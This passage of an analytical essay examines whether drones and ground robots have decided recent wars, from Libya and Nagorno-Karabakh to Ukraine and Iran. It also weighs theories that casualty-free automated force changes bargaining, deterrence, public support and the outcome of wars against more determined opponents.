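Independent analysts confirm that the Ukrainians advanced a long way. The Kyiv Independent's *Through the fog of war, Ukraine reveals 'Operation Vivaldi' counterattack near Lyman* (2026) cites the French analyst Clement Molin, who estimated in early September from satellite images and geolocated footage that Ukraine had probably retaken more than 200 square kilometres. Pro-war Russian bloggers also acknowledged the advance.

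The casualty claims are much harder to accept. In *Third Army Corps completes Operation "Vivaldi"*, Biletskyi puts Russian losses at more than 8,000 killed and wounded, and Ukrainian losses at one-seventh of that. That would be about 1,100 Ukrainian casualties, or four for each square kilometre retaken. By Ukraine's figures, Russia lost about 350 people for each square kilometre it captured in November. Even a well-planned surprise attack would rarely explain such a difference, and both numbers come from Ukraine, which benefits from the comparison.

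The methods resemble those a robotic offensive would need in theory. In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi liberates 3 more settlements, inflicts 2,000 Russian losses* (2026), Biletskyi says his troops tricked the Russians into using up their reserves on the wrong axis. They also jammed Russian drones and struck supply routes. Large drones dropped ground robots behind Russian positions, and old armoured vehicles packed with explosives drove forward by remote control. Small groups of infantry then took the ground.

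UA.News' *Ukraine says it regained 277 km² during Operation Vivaldi*, a summary of a Japan Times report, says commanders admitted that such an operation would be hard to repeat because so many systems have to work together. Christopher Tuck, an analyst at King's College London, called the operation a limited, local success that nevertheless disrupted a Russian attempt to get around Ukraine's main defensive belt.

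About two weeks after Vivaldi ended, Ukrainian forces in the same area apparently sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), citing Russian sources, reports that 18 carried two single-shot grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives. The Russians say they spotted the robots as they approached and destroyed them with FPV drones and drones that drop bombs.

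The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, so the number of robots and the result come from only one side. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that Russian drones "won this time" but expects later attempts to do better as production grows. 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026), a summary of Axe's article, adds that there is no clear evidence any robots reached the Russian positions.

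Robots probably succeed when supported by infantry, jamming and deception, and fail without that support. But this attack is only weak evidence of this, because nobody outside the two armies knows whether infantry or jammers supported the robots.

### Iran, and the five wars compared

In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States, a much richer air power, fought a country with thousands of cheap drones. Scharre's count of American strikes does not show how many came from uncrewed aircraft, so the war offers little evidence about whether automation made the American campaign more effective. It offers more evidence about the weaker side's use of cheap drones. Countries in the region sometimes used $4 million missiles to shoot down Iranian drones costing $50,000, according to Kottasová and colleagues. The drones imposed costs on Iran's opponents but did not defeat any of them. Scharre judges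 that the United States did not achieve its aims, which suggests that the far larger American effort was not politically decisive either.

| War | Who had more automated force | Military result | Political result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2019–2020 | The LNA at first, then the GNA | The GNA broke the siege of Tripoli | Ceasefire, country still divided | Turkish air defences and jamming, mercenaries |
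| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Azerbaijan, by far | Azerbaijan won in 44 days | Armenia gave up territory, and Azerbaijan took the rest in 2023 | Higher spending, old Armenian air defences, training, Turkish help |
| Tigray, 2021 | The Ethiopian government | Tigrayan forces retreated, but fought again in 2022 | Peace agreement in 2022 | Long supply lines, new recruits, militias |
| Ukraine, 2022 to late 2026 | Both sides, with a recent Ukrainian advantage in drones | Neither side won, and the front almost stopped moving | No settlement | Russian numbers, allied aid to Ukraine, mines and artillery |
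| Iran, 2026 | Unclear: Iran used thousands of drones against a much richer air power | American strikes did not prevent large Iranian attacks | The United States missed its aims, in Scharre's judgement | American air power, Iranian missiles, aims that strikes may not be able to achieve |

Only Azerbaijan turned an advantage in automated force into something like a decisive victory, and it had most other advantages as well.

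### How the sceptics' case has held up

Calcara and colleagues finished their study just as Russia invaded Ukraine. They concluded that drones had not favoured the attacker, helped weaker sides or removed the need for close combat. The fighting since then supports some of these conclusions more strongly than others.

Their conclusion about attackers has held up best, though partly for a different reason. They expected air defences and jamming to keep drones from getting through. That describes large drones well, but FPV drones are too cheap and numerous for an army to shoot them all down with missiles. Armies haven't stopped these drones from flying and have used them to keep each other's troops from moving, which mostly helps the defender.

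The conclusion that drones don't help weaker sides now looks too strong. Calcara and colleagues reasoned that if drones helped the weak, the losing sides in their three wars would have turned to them, and they found no sign of this. Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, has turned to drones on an enormous scale. Kottasová and colleagues report that ISW thinks Ukraine's superiority in drones has probably helped stall Russian advances.

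The war at sea is an even clearer example. Ukraine had almost no navy, but Kirichenko reports that its naval drones have sunk or damaged more than a dozen Russian warships and forced the rest of the Black Sea Fleet to leave occupied Crimea.

Calcara and colleagues also made a narrower claim, that drones alone could not overcome conventional inferiority, and the war in Ukraine has not disproved it. Ukraine has had artillery, air defences and foreign money as well as drones, and after almost five years it has not driven Russia out. Drones seem to have made a weaker country much harder to defeat without giving it the means to win.

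The evidence suggests that close combat has become rarer but that armies still need it to take ground. Biletskyi says in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* that infantry now performs 10% of the tasks it did before drones became a constant threat, and his corps wanted to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026. According to the same article, robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can.

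In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" in wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down. Their prediction still fits most of the evidence, although their reason applies mainly to large drones.

The military analyst Amos Fox goes further in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, calling drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they cannot take territory, hold it or protect a population. Fox is largely right about these limits, but they don't make drones irrelevant. Russia's main aim in 2026 was to take territory, and drones helped prevent it.

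Calcara and colleagues also note that an outside power can rebalance a drone war by giving its ally air defences, jammers and trained crews. Turkey did this in Libya within months. Russian jammers and newer air defences began to bring down Azerbaijani drones over Nagorno-Karabakh, but too few arrived, and too late, to change the result. An advantage in drones is therefore more likely to be decisive if the war ends before anyone helps the losing side.

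### What a few wars can't show

Five wars are too few to measure the effect of automation, because too many other things differ between them. Azerbaijan had more money, better training, a powerful ally and favourable geography as well as more drones. All of these favoured Azerbaijan, so we can't tell from that war how much any one of them mattered. *The drone revolution?* notes that most studies of whether drones work in military campaigns focus on American interventions, whose lessons may not apply elsewhere.

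Calcara and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by choosing wars that seemed especially likely to show a drone revolution. If drones didn't transform even those wars, they probably didn't transform wars in which armies used fewer of them. This method is good for testing whether drones decide wars by themselves, but poor for finding out whether they raise one side's chance of winning from, say, 50% to 70%, because a side with a 70% chance still loses 30% of the time.

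Another difficulty is that weapons work in combination. In Libya the TB2s needed jammers, and the jammers were useful largely because drones could exploit the jamming. Removing either might have undone most of the gain, so there is no good way to say what share of the victory was due to drones.

Changes within a single war are more informative, because the two sides and the terrain stay roughly the same, but they can still mislead. In Ukraine, robot missions more than quadrupled between January and October 2026 while Russia's advance almost stopped, but the robots mostly carried supplies, and many other things changed in the same months. Both armies also had huge numbers of drones in November 2024 and November 2025, when Russia gained about 700 square kilometres each time, so the presence of drones alone can't explain why the front later stalled. Possible explanations include an improvement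 in Ukraine's drones relative to Russia's and Russian exhaustion after years of heavy losses.

The stalemate also doesn't show that automated force is weak, since two automated armies can reach a stalemate whether automation helps a little or a lot. Suppose two equal armies fight, and automation makes an army's effort five times as effective. If both automate, the odds stay even. If only one does, its chance of winning under the contest success function rises to 83% when m = 1 and 96% when m = 2.

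Evidence from one-sided contests is harder to find. Apart from Tigray, the nearest examples are American drones against the Islamic State and Turkish drones against Kurdish groups in Syria. Calcara and colleagues agree that drones worked well in these campaigns, where opponents had little air defence. But in both cases the side with the drones was also far richer, and local troops did much of the ground fighting, so these campaigns don't show the effect of automation alone either.

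The assault by 28 robots leaves the same question unanswered. Russian drones seem to have stopped it, and an opponent without drones would have had to rely on mines, artillery and soldiers with anti-tank weapons. The robots might still have failed against those defenses, but it's impossible to tell from the fighting in Ukraine, because both sides have drones.

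## Does fighting without casualties make wars less decisive?

Ukraine and Russia have automated more of their fighting than any armies before them, and their soldiers are still dying in very large numbers. If machines eventually take most people off the battlefield, governments will still spend money and lose equipment, but far fewer of their people will be killed or injured. Gartzke expects lower losses to make conflict more frequent and "less definitive", because each side learns what the other will endure through fighting that inflicts heavy losses.

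### War as failed bargaining

Gartzke builds on a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon about why wars happen. Wars are expensive and nearly always end in some kind of settlement, so both sides would do better to agree on that settlement without fighting.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. Country A has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both of them than war.

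Fearon gives three reasons why countries may miss such a deal. First, some prizes are hard to divide, although he thinks a side payment can usually solve this. Second, a deal may not hold. A country that is growing stronger can accept terms now and demand more later, so its declining rival may prefer to fight at once. Third, the two sides may disagree about how a war would go. Each knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does and has a reason to exaggerate them, so neither can trust the other's claims.

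This kind of disagreement can prevent a deal when it is larger than the combined cost of fighting. If B thinks A has only a 50% chance of winning, B will give up at most 50 + 10 = 60. A wants at least 50, so they can still make a deal. But if machines cut the cost of war to 2 for each side, A wants at least 58 and B will give up at most 52, so the same disagreement leads to war.

Fighting reduces the disagreement, because both sides see who is winning and how much the other will put up with. If each side loses 10 points by fighting, they can settle once their estimates are within 20 points of each other, but if each loses only 2, their estimates have to be within 4. Wars with smaller losses can therefore start over smaller disagreements, and the two sides have to learn more before they can settle.

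Gartzke's main worry is that the two sides learn less about each other from fighting without casualties. Battles between robots show whose robots are better, so both sides learn about strength, but they learn much less about resolve, because a government that risks only machines hasn't shown that it would risk anything it values more.

### When only one side risks people

Gartzke treats American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen as early examples of one-sided automated war. To illustrate the problem he sees, suppose a government is trying to drive a militia out of a border province, and the militia doesn't know how much the government cares. A committed government would accept 1,000 deaths before giving up, while a half-hearted one would accept only 20. The militia thinks the two are equally likely.

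If a government loses 50 soldiers and stays, the militia learns that the government is committed, because a half-hearted one would have left. The militia then has a good reason to negotiate. But the militia learns almost nothing if the government loses 50 robots instead, because a half-hearted government would have stayed too. It may even doubt the government's commitment more, since a half-hearted government that would never have sent soldiers might well send robots.

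The militia still sees a fair chance that a few dozen deaths would make the government leave, but the government has no soldiers on the battlefield to kill. Gartzke therefore expects weaker sides to attack leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians instead. He cites the precedent of Somalia, where the killing of 18 American soldiers in 1993 persuaded President Bill Clinton to withdraw. He also expects weaker sides to hide in cities and avoid battles they would lose, which would prolong these wars.

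He expects a weaker side that cares little about the dispute to concede or accept a compromise, so automation should bring peace in some places. In others, the stronger side will use force over matters it would once have considered too minor to risk soldiers for.

Attacks may change how many deaths a government will accept, though the militia example assumes they don't. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States in September 2001, and the American government responded by invading Afghanistan. A weaker side that attacks civilians to find out how committed a government is may make it more committed.

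### When both sides send machines

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have 1,000 combat robots costing $2 million apiece. A destroys all of B's robots and has 400 left. B has lost $2 billion but no people. A then demands that B end an alliance, which B values at $20 billion.

B can refuse and start building new robots. If it loses $2 billion each time A defeats a new army, it would have to lose ten more armies before refusing cost it as much as the alliance is worth. B should concede only if it believes A will keep fighting that long, and winning one fairly cheap battle doesn't show that A will. B could also refuse without rebuilding. A would then have no army to destroy and would need another way to pressure B.

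According to Gartzke, the winner can offer generous terms, which the loser may accept if the dispute isn't very important. It can capture or destroy the loser's robot factories, which prevents rearmament but doesn't force the loser to agree to anything. Or it can threaten civilians, and Gartzke expects at least one side to do this in serious disputes. The loser has the same incentive as the winner, because a country that replaced its soldiers with machines has shown that it is sensitive to casualties.

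Gartzke's main historical evidence is the Second World War. Britain and the United States built bomber fleets partly to avoid another war in the trenches. They planned to hit military targets accurately but ended up destroying cities. Gartzke also argues that Japan kept preparing to resist while its industry was in ruins, and changed course only after the atomic bombs.

This evidence is mixed. Gartzke himself explains that the Allies turned to bombing cities partly because their crews could rarely hit anything smaller, and modern drones are accurate enough to largely solve that problem. American firebombing had killed very large numbers of Japanese civilians before August 1945, yet Japan had not surrendered. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week as the atomic bombings, and historians still disagree about which of these events did most to bring about the surrender.

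The war in Ukraine doesn't properly test the case where both sides automate their forces, because soldiers are still in range. Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukrainian cities with drones, as Gartzke would predict, but it can't be doing so because there are too few soldiers to kill.

### Losers who can't refuse

In the robot example, A wants B to change its policy, which B can refuse to do. If A wanted an island instead, it could land its remaining 400 robots there, and B would have nothing to stop them with. Gartzke's argument about the loser's consent therefore applies mainly to coercion. He even thinks cheap ground robots may make occupation attractive again.

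In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks without getting Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait. Gartzke uses this to show that destroying property may not coerce a determined leader. After the bombing, ground forces drove the Iraqi army out in about four days. Saddam's consent mattered much less once his troops could no longer hold Kuwait. Robots could drive out an army this way only if they could take and hold ground, which they have rarely done without infantry.

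Gartzke also argues that wars with heavy loss of life are more likely to end a dispute, which otherwise tends to "fester". There are exceptions in both directions. India's capture of Goa has lasted, although only dozens of people died in it. The Korean War killed millions, yet it ended near the line where it began and without a peace treaty. Portugal couldn't realistically retake Goa, whereas both Korean governments survived with powerful allies. Whether the loser can try again seems to matter at least as much as how many people died.

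### Other costs that show resolve

Gartzke accepts that any costly act can reveal resolve, even if nobody dies, and that losing industry, infrastructure or information systems would deeply affect a society. But he argues that governments buy robots to make war cheaper, so the loss of robots is limited and both sides can estimate it in advance. If both sides know what the robots are worth, they can account for the losses when they bargain, and they will learn little new when the losses happen.

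Replacing destroyed machines is a stronger sign of resolve in a long war than in a small one. Over several years, it may mean higher taxes, less investment and fewer consumer goods, and nobody knows in advance how long a public will accept this. It is also a stronger sign from a poorer country, because a billion dollars' worth of machines is about 0.5% of Ukraine's annual output but only about 0.003% of America's. A poor country that keeps replacing its robots could therefore show a lot of resolve without losing a soldier.

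Governments can also take actions that might start a larger war, and that danger is a harm even before anyone has died. Gartzke compares this to Cold War brinkmanship at a much lower level of violence, in which one side usually, but not always, backs down.

A government with robots can still send people. Doing so might signal commitment more strongly than it does today, because everyone would know that the government had a safer option. In the earlier example, a committed government could station some soldiers in the province to show the militia its commitment. But this would give up part of the advantage of having robots, and it would give the militia people to attack.

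### Threats that are cheap to carry out

*Deterrence in the Drone Age* (Zegart, 2014) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the low cost of drones. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, responds to the traditional view that commitments requiring large sacrifices make the most convincing threats. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows that it will fight, because it can no longer retreat. American troops in Germany served a similar purpose during the Cold War. They were too few to defeat a Soviet invasion, but their deaths would have drawn the United States into the war.

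Zegart objects that such commitments show only a willingness to start fighting, whereas "the true test of political resolve is not initiating combat but sustaining it" (quoted in Roll Call's *The Drone Debate*, 2015). She argues that a country fighting with drones loses fewer of its own people and needs less money and political will. In 2014 a Reaper drone cost about $12 million and a crewed F-22 fighter ten times as much, while keeping one American in Afghanistan for a year cost $2.1 million. A public that would tire of casualties may support drone strikes for years.

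In the militia example, she and Gartzke can agree that neither a committed government nor a half-hearted one has much reason to withdraw its robots, yet disagree about what follows. If the militia can't hurt anyone the government cares about, either kind of government will stay, so the militia can't outlast it and should negotiate. But if the militia can kill people elsewhere, the government's commitment matters again, and the militia has a reason to keep fighting. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the weaker side can attack people away from the battlefield.

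Gartzke comes close to Zegart's position when he writes that both sides can demonstrate resolve by enduring a long, low-intensity conflict. But a side that loses only machines endures very little, so he would expect demonstrating resolve this way to take a long time.

Even a completely believable threat, such as ten more years of bombing, may fail if the target can bear the harm. Zegart thinks precise drones will do disproportionate harm to the target, which is plausible for a few leaders in hiding but less so for a dispersed movement that can replace its leaders.

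Zegart tested her view between 2015 and 2017 by surveying 259 experienced foreign military officers who were taking classes at the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. According to Stanford's account of the research, costly threats were less credible than theorists had assumed, and drones may signal resolve more effectively because a country can keep using them.

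The officers are better judges of military threats than most survey respondents, but they were judging hypothetical conflicts, and someone can find a threat credible and still not give in to it. Zegart's claim also covers only advanced uncrewed fighter jets, which were still in development at the time, held by a state whose opponent has no armed drones. She expects opponents to develop countermeasures, so the advantage may be temporary. She also served on the board of Kratos, a company that makes combat drones, which gives her an interest in the subject but doesn't show that she is wrong.

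### Public support for sending machines

If drones make governments readier to use force, one likely reason is that voters object less. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, tested this in 2016 with an experiment described in CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. It asked people about a territorial dispute involving their own country or a close ally. A random half of them read about drones and the other half about crewed aircraft. The American public sample had 259 respondents:

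| Proposed action | Support, drone | Support, crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50% chance of losing them | 52% | about 42% |
| Shoot down the other country's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the next enemy military plane | 23% | 64% |

The 42% is approximate because CNAS says only that support "dropped by 10 percent", which probably means ten percentage points.

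These answers suggest that drones could cause more incidents but fewer serious ones. If the percentages were the chances of each step in a crisis, a shootdown would follow 37% of the time with drones (0.52 × 0.72) and 19% of the time with crewed aircraft. Further escalation would follow 9% of the time with drones and 12% with crewed aircraft. This is only an illustration, because approval in a survey isn't the probability that a government acts, but it fits Gartzke's expectation of frequent, low-intensity force.

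CNAS also surveyed 656 people with more knowledge of defence, nearly half of whom had served in the military, and 263 members of the Indian public. Like the American public, both groups were significantly more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, although the difference was largest among the American public. The defence group's answers on escalation were very close to the American public's. The Indian respondents were much more willing to escalate even after losing a drone, and whether the lost aircraft was crewed made only a small, statistically insignificant difference to their answers. CNAS suggests that they may be more used to border clashes because of Kashmir. None of the samples was representative, since CNAS recruited both public groups through an online job marketplace and the defence group through email, the web and social media.

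Saving soldiers' lives may matter less to voters in other countries. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone et al., 2025) reports survey experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany. Telling people that drones reduce the risk to soldiers did not significantly change their support for drone strikes compared with traditional military operations. Perhaps they already knew this, or perhaps other concerns mattered more to them.

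Some people also support drones because they misunderstand them. In a separate survey, CNAS (2016) found that 67% of respondents wrongly believed drones survive better than crewed aircraft in high-threat environments. Such support could fall once people saw how many drones an enemy can shoot down in a war.

### Wargames about lost drones

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, studied how military professionals respond when an enemy destroys one of their aircraft. He divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis between two fictional countries. The United States supported one country, and the other had shot down an American reconnaissance plane. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four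 people aboard had died.

All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said, and some players joked about sending the enemy a bill. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only 1 time in 35.

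Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. They did so even when the pilot survived and was captured or rescued, so they weren't reacting only to deaths.

Real incidents have followed a similar pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

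These results support part of Gartzke's argument. If losing a drone provokes so little reaction, destroying drones probably puts little pressure on a government to concede, and the enemy learns little from the government's restraint about what it would do if people died. But the drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg expected about looking weak, and several players wanted to deter further attacks, so the loss of a machine can still test a government's resolve.

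The results also give some reason to worry less about more frequent conflict. If both sides can lose drones without feeling obliged to retaliate, they have more chances to stop before a war begins. This effect may be limited, since Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from a country with few drones. In another wargame, he found that players were also more willing to attack a rival's drones when they thought retaliation was unlikely.

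We can't tell from these findings whether automated wars last longer or leave more unresolved. Each team in the main wargame made one set of decisions about one incident and faced no opposing team that could learn from them. The players were also planning a response for a military commander, whereas elected leaders might worry more about public opinion.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

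A wargame could test the disagreement between Gartzke and Zegart more directly by putting players on the weaker side. Researchers could tell some teams that their stronger opponent was still fighting after losing 50 soldiers, and tell others that it was still fighting after losing 50 robots. They could also vary whether the teams could attack the opponent's population. If Gartzke is right, the teams facing robots should hold out longer and choose civilian targets more often when they can reach them. If Zegart is right, those teams should concede sooner, especially when they can't attack civilians.

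Wars in which both sides fight with machines need a different test, because defeating a robot army matters only if the loser stays defeated. Researchers would need to record whether the loser accepted the terms, rebuilt its forces or attacked again, and compare disputes over territory with disputes over policy. Gartzke's argument would gain support if losers often refused policy demands after losing only machines, and lose support if they usually gave in before anyone attacked their population or industry.

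A long war with many drones isn't enough to show that Gartzke is right, because wars can drag on for other reasons. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) attributes the lack of a decisive advantage from drones in Ukraine partly to both sides adapting quickly. That explanation would hold even if both sides learned from every battle exactly how much the other was willing to lose.

Comparing past wars is also difficult because governments may choose machines when they care less about a dispute. A drone campaign might last for years without a result because the government never cared enough to send troops, and researchers would wrongly blame the drones. Lin-Greenberg notes that countries have also used drones in disputes with powerful rivals, so using drones doesn't always mean a government cares less. The most useful comparisons would be campaigns in which a government replaced crewed aircraft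 with drones for practical reasons, such as a shortage of pilots, while its aims and opponent stayed the same. Captured documents or interviews could then show whether the opponent saw the change as weakness or as a sign that the campaign could go on indefinitely.

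## Can automated force overcome a more determined opponent?

A government that fights with machines may be able to keep going for years, but an opponent who cares more about the outcome may hold out just as long. Resolve affects how long soldiers keep fighting when they could run or surrender, and whether people under occupation go on resisting after they have lost every battle.

### Soldiers who break and machines that don't

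In Lanchester's equations, both sides fight until one has nothing left, but real armies usually give up much earlier. In June 2014, perhaps 1,500 Islamic State fighters attacked Mosul, where the Iraqi army had many times as many troops on paper, and most of the garrison fled within days.

In *Will to Fight* (2018), RAND researchers led by Ben Connable identified factors, such as leadership, training and cohesion, that make a unit more or less willing to fight, and built some of them into a US Army simulation of infantry combat. Adding these factors always changed the results, sometimes significantly. This shows that simulations that leave out the will to fight can mislead planners. It is weaker evidence about how much resolve matters in a real battle, because the researchers had to decide how strongly fear and cohesion would affect each simulated soldier.

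Robots that never retreat could beat a larger human force even if each robot is only as effective as a soldier. Suppose 1,000 soldiers will retreat once they have lost 300, while the robots fight until the last one is destroyed. Under the square law, it takes at least √(1,000² − 700²), or about 714, robots to make the soldiers retreat. Under the linear law, about 300 are enough. The robots could therefore beat a human force 1.4 to 3.3 times their size, depending on which law applies.

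The robots' advantage shrinks if the human side is unusually determined. If the soldiers will accept 800 losses before they retreat, the other side needs about 980 robots under the square law and 800 under the linear law. Robots therefore help more against reluctant conscripts than against people defending their homes.

An army of machines can still collapse if new jamming disables it or if the operators, mechanics and commanders behind it lose heart. Fighting until every robot is destroyed isn't always wise either, since a unit that retreats in time can fight again.

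### Surrendering to a machine

Soldiers have surrendered to machines since at least 1991, when Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a small reconnaissance drone. The drone was spotting targets for an American battleship, and the Iraqis knew that shelling usually followed it. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled his surrender to a Ukrainian drone, then followed it across the battlefield to Ukrainian lines. In 2025, Russian soldiers in Kharkiv Oblast surrendered to a ground robot by holding up a cardboard sign. Ukraine publishes instructions for Russian soldiers who want to surrender to a drone.

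In each of these cases, a person was watching through the camera. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of such surrenders, or compared how readily soldiers surrender to machines and to people. Armies also have more reason to release a video of a successful surrender than one of a drone killing a soldier who was trying to surrender.

Accepting surrender may be much harder for an autonomous weapon than for a human soldier. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that recognising surrender means working out what people intend, which is difficult for a machine. If soldiers believe that a weapon will kill them whatever they do, they have no reason to stop fighting, so the weapon could strengthen their resolve. An army that wants its enemies to surrender quickly therefore has a practical reason to keep a person monitoring its autonomous weapons.

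### How often the weaker side wins

Many weaker sides have avoided the kind of battle in which robots would do well. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least five times the power of the other. He measured power as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong countries usually have commitments elsewhere. In Vietnam, the ratio was about 53 to 1 in favour of the United States and its allies.

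The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars. Arreguín-Toft explains this by whether the two sides' strategies match or clash. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one tries to destroy its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, systematically breaking the laws of war, mostly by attacking civilians. He also counts strategic bombing as barbarism if the attacker keeps killing civilians after learning that the bombing isn't working.

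When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the time, and the wars lasted 2.7 years on average. When one side used a direct strategy and the other an indirect one, the weaker side won 63% of the time, and the wars averaged 4.9 years. Arreguín-Toft thinks delay defeats the stronger side, because its leaders expect a quick victory and have to escalate or look incompetent when it doesn't come.

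If he is right, better machines for destroying armies give a weaker opponent even more reason to avoid open battle. American forces destroyed North Vietnam's regular units so effectively that its leaders shifted more effort to guerrilla warfare.

The numbers behind the theory are smaller than the percentages suggest. The counts in the last column below follow from the shares that Arreguín-Toft gives for each period:

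| Period | Asymmetric wars | Wars with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 2 |
| 1850–1899 | 69 | 7 |
| 1900–1949 | 31 | 5 |
| 1950–1998 | 36 | 8 |

The two sides used opposite strategies in only 22 of the 170 wars, so the 63% figure represents about 14 victories by the weaker side. The weaker side won about 50 wars in all, and about 36 of those victories came when the strategies matched, although the theory predicts that the weaker side will lose such wars.

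The theory also explains little of the change over time. The weaker side won roughly one war in eight in the early nineteenth century and more than half after 1950. The share of wars with opposite strategies rose by only 16 percentage points, and the weaker side's chance of winning was 39 points higher in those wars, so the shift accounts for only about six points of the rise. Arreguín-Toft mentions three rival explanations: more of the strong countries were democracies, which may fight less well than authoritarian states; modern small arms spread to poorer countries; and nationalism grew. Machines might make up for poor fighting by democracies, but they would not reduce insurgents' access to small arms or make people less nationalist.

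His results also depend on how he coded the wars. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. This makes sense for studying why strong countries fail, but it overstates how often weak ones get what they want. He also assigned each war one combination of strategies, although the war in Vietnam had four. When he analysed the phases separately, the weaker side's success rate when the two sides used opposite strategies rose from 63% to 78%. This supports his argument, but it depends on judging who won each phase of a war.

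### Unequal stakes

Andrew Mack, whose theory Arreguín-Toft was trying to improve on, put more weight on what each side has to lose. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) argues that a war in a colony or a distant country is total for the insurgents, whose home is occupied, but limited for the outside power, because the insurgents can't invade it and so don't threaten its survival.

For the same reason, insurgents can't force the outside power to leave by destroying its troops, because it can always send more. At the peak of the Vietnam War, American troops there amounted to less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population. The limit on sending more was political. Insurgents win, even without winning on the battlefield, when the war divides the other side's society and government so badly that its leaders can't continue.

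France's wars in Indochina and Algeria show how this works. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000, but it withdrew in 1954 despite having nearly 200,000 troops there. Its defeat at Dien Bien Phu involved only 3% of those forces. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' network in the capital, partly through torture. The rebels never regained the military initiative, but France still left within four years. Mack argues that most French opponents of the war cared less about the harm to Algerians than about the harm to France.

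Using machines in place of soldiers would reduce the number of soldiers killed. If those deaths are the main reason a public turns against a war, a government that sends robots could occupy a country for much longer. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", but that holds only if the conventional army eventually gives up. An occupier might never have to give up if its voters barely notice the war.

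The end of the American war in Afghanistan gives some reason to doubt that automated force can overcome a more determined opponent. Fewer than 30 American service members died there in each year from 2015 to 2020, yet two presidents of different parties decided to withdraw. The war was still expensive, and few Americans thought it would succeed. Mack's article considers the economic and political burden of a war as well as the casualties, and a limited war has to compete with a government's other goals for money and political support. An occupation by robots would probably last longer than one by conscripts, but it would still have to seem worth the money.

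Arreguín-Toft objects that power is a poor guide to how much a country cares. Strong countries sometimes persuade themselves that a minor war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa in 1899 because it thought the sea route to India depended on the Cape. Their resolve may also grow once they are fighting. This matters for automation because robots help an occupier most when casualties would otherwise make it quit. If it already cares enough to accept heavy losses, robots add fighting strength but have much less effect on how long it will keep fighting.

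Machines also don't lower the insurgents' stakes, and may raise them if people find it humiliating to live under foreign robots or if the occupier seems unlikely ever to leave. And, as Gartzke argues, insurgents learn little about how committed the occupier is when it loses robots.

### Aims that need the loser's cooperation

Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, argues that military strength matters most when a strong state can achieve its aim by force alone, and that resolve matters more when the aim requires the target to comply. Strong states are more likely to underestimate the cost of a war that depends on resolve, because resolve is harder to assess in advance than military strength.

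According to *Power play*, a University of Georgia article, driving Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait in 1991 and overthrowing his government in 2003 required only force, and both happened fairly quickly. But ending the sectarian violence and building support for the next government required Iraqis to cooperate.

In a 2008 article, Sullivan measured the difference in military interventions by major powers. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarises the results:

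| Type of aim | Average length | Main aim achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable by force alone | 15 months | 75% |
| Needs the target to comply | 36 months | Under 50% |

A later study by Sullivan and Michael Koch found a larger gap. It compared the outcomes of 126 wars fought by great powers since the Second World War with those powers' original political aims. According to World Politics Review's *Under the Influence*, great powers succeeded almost every time they tried to overthrow a government or defend an ally, but less than a third of the time when they tried to impose a policy.

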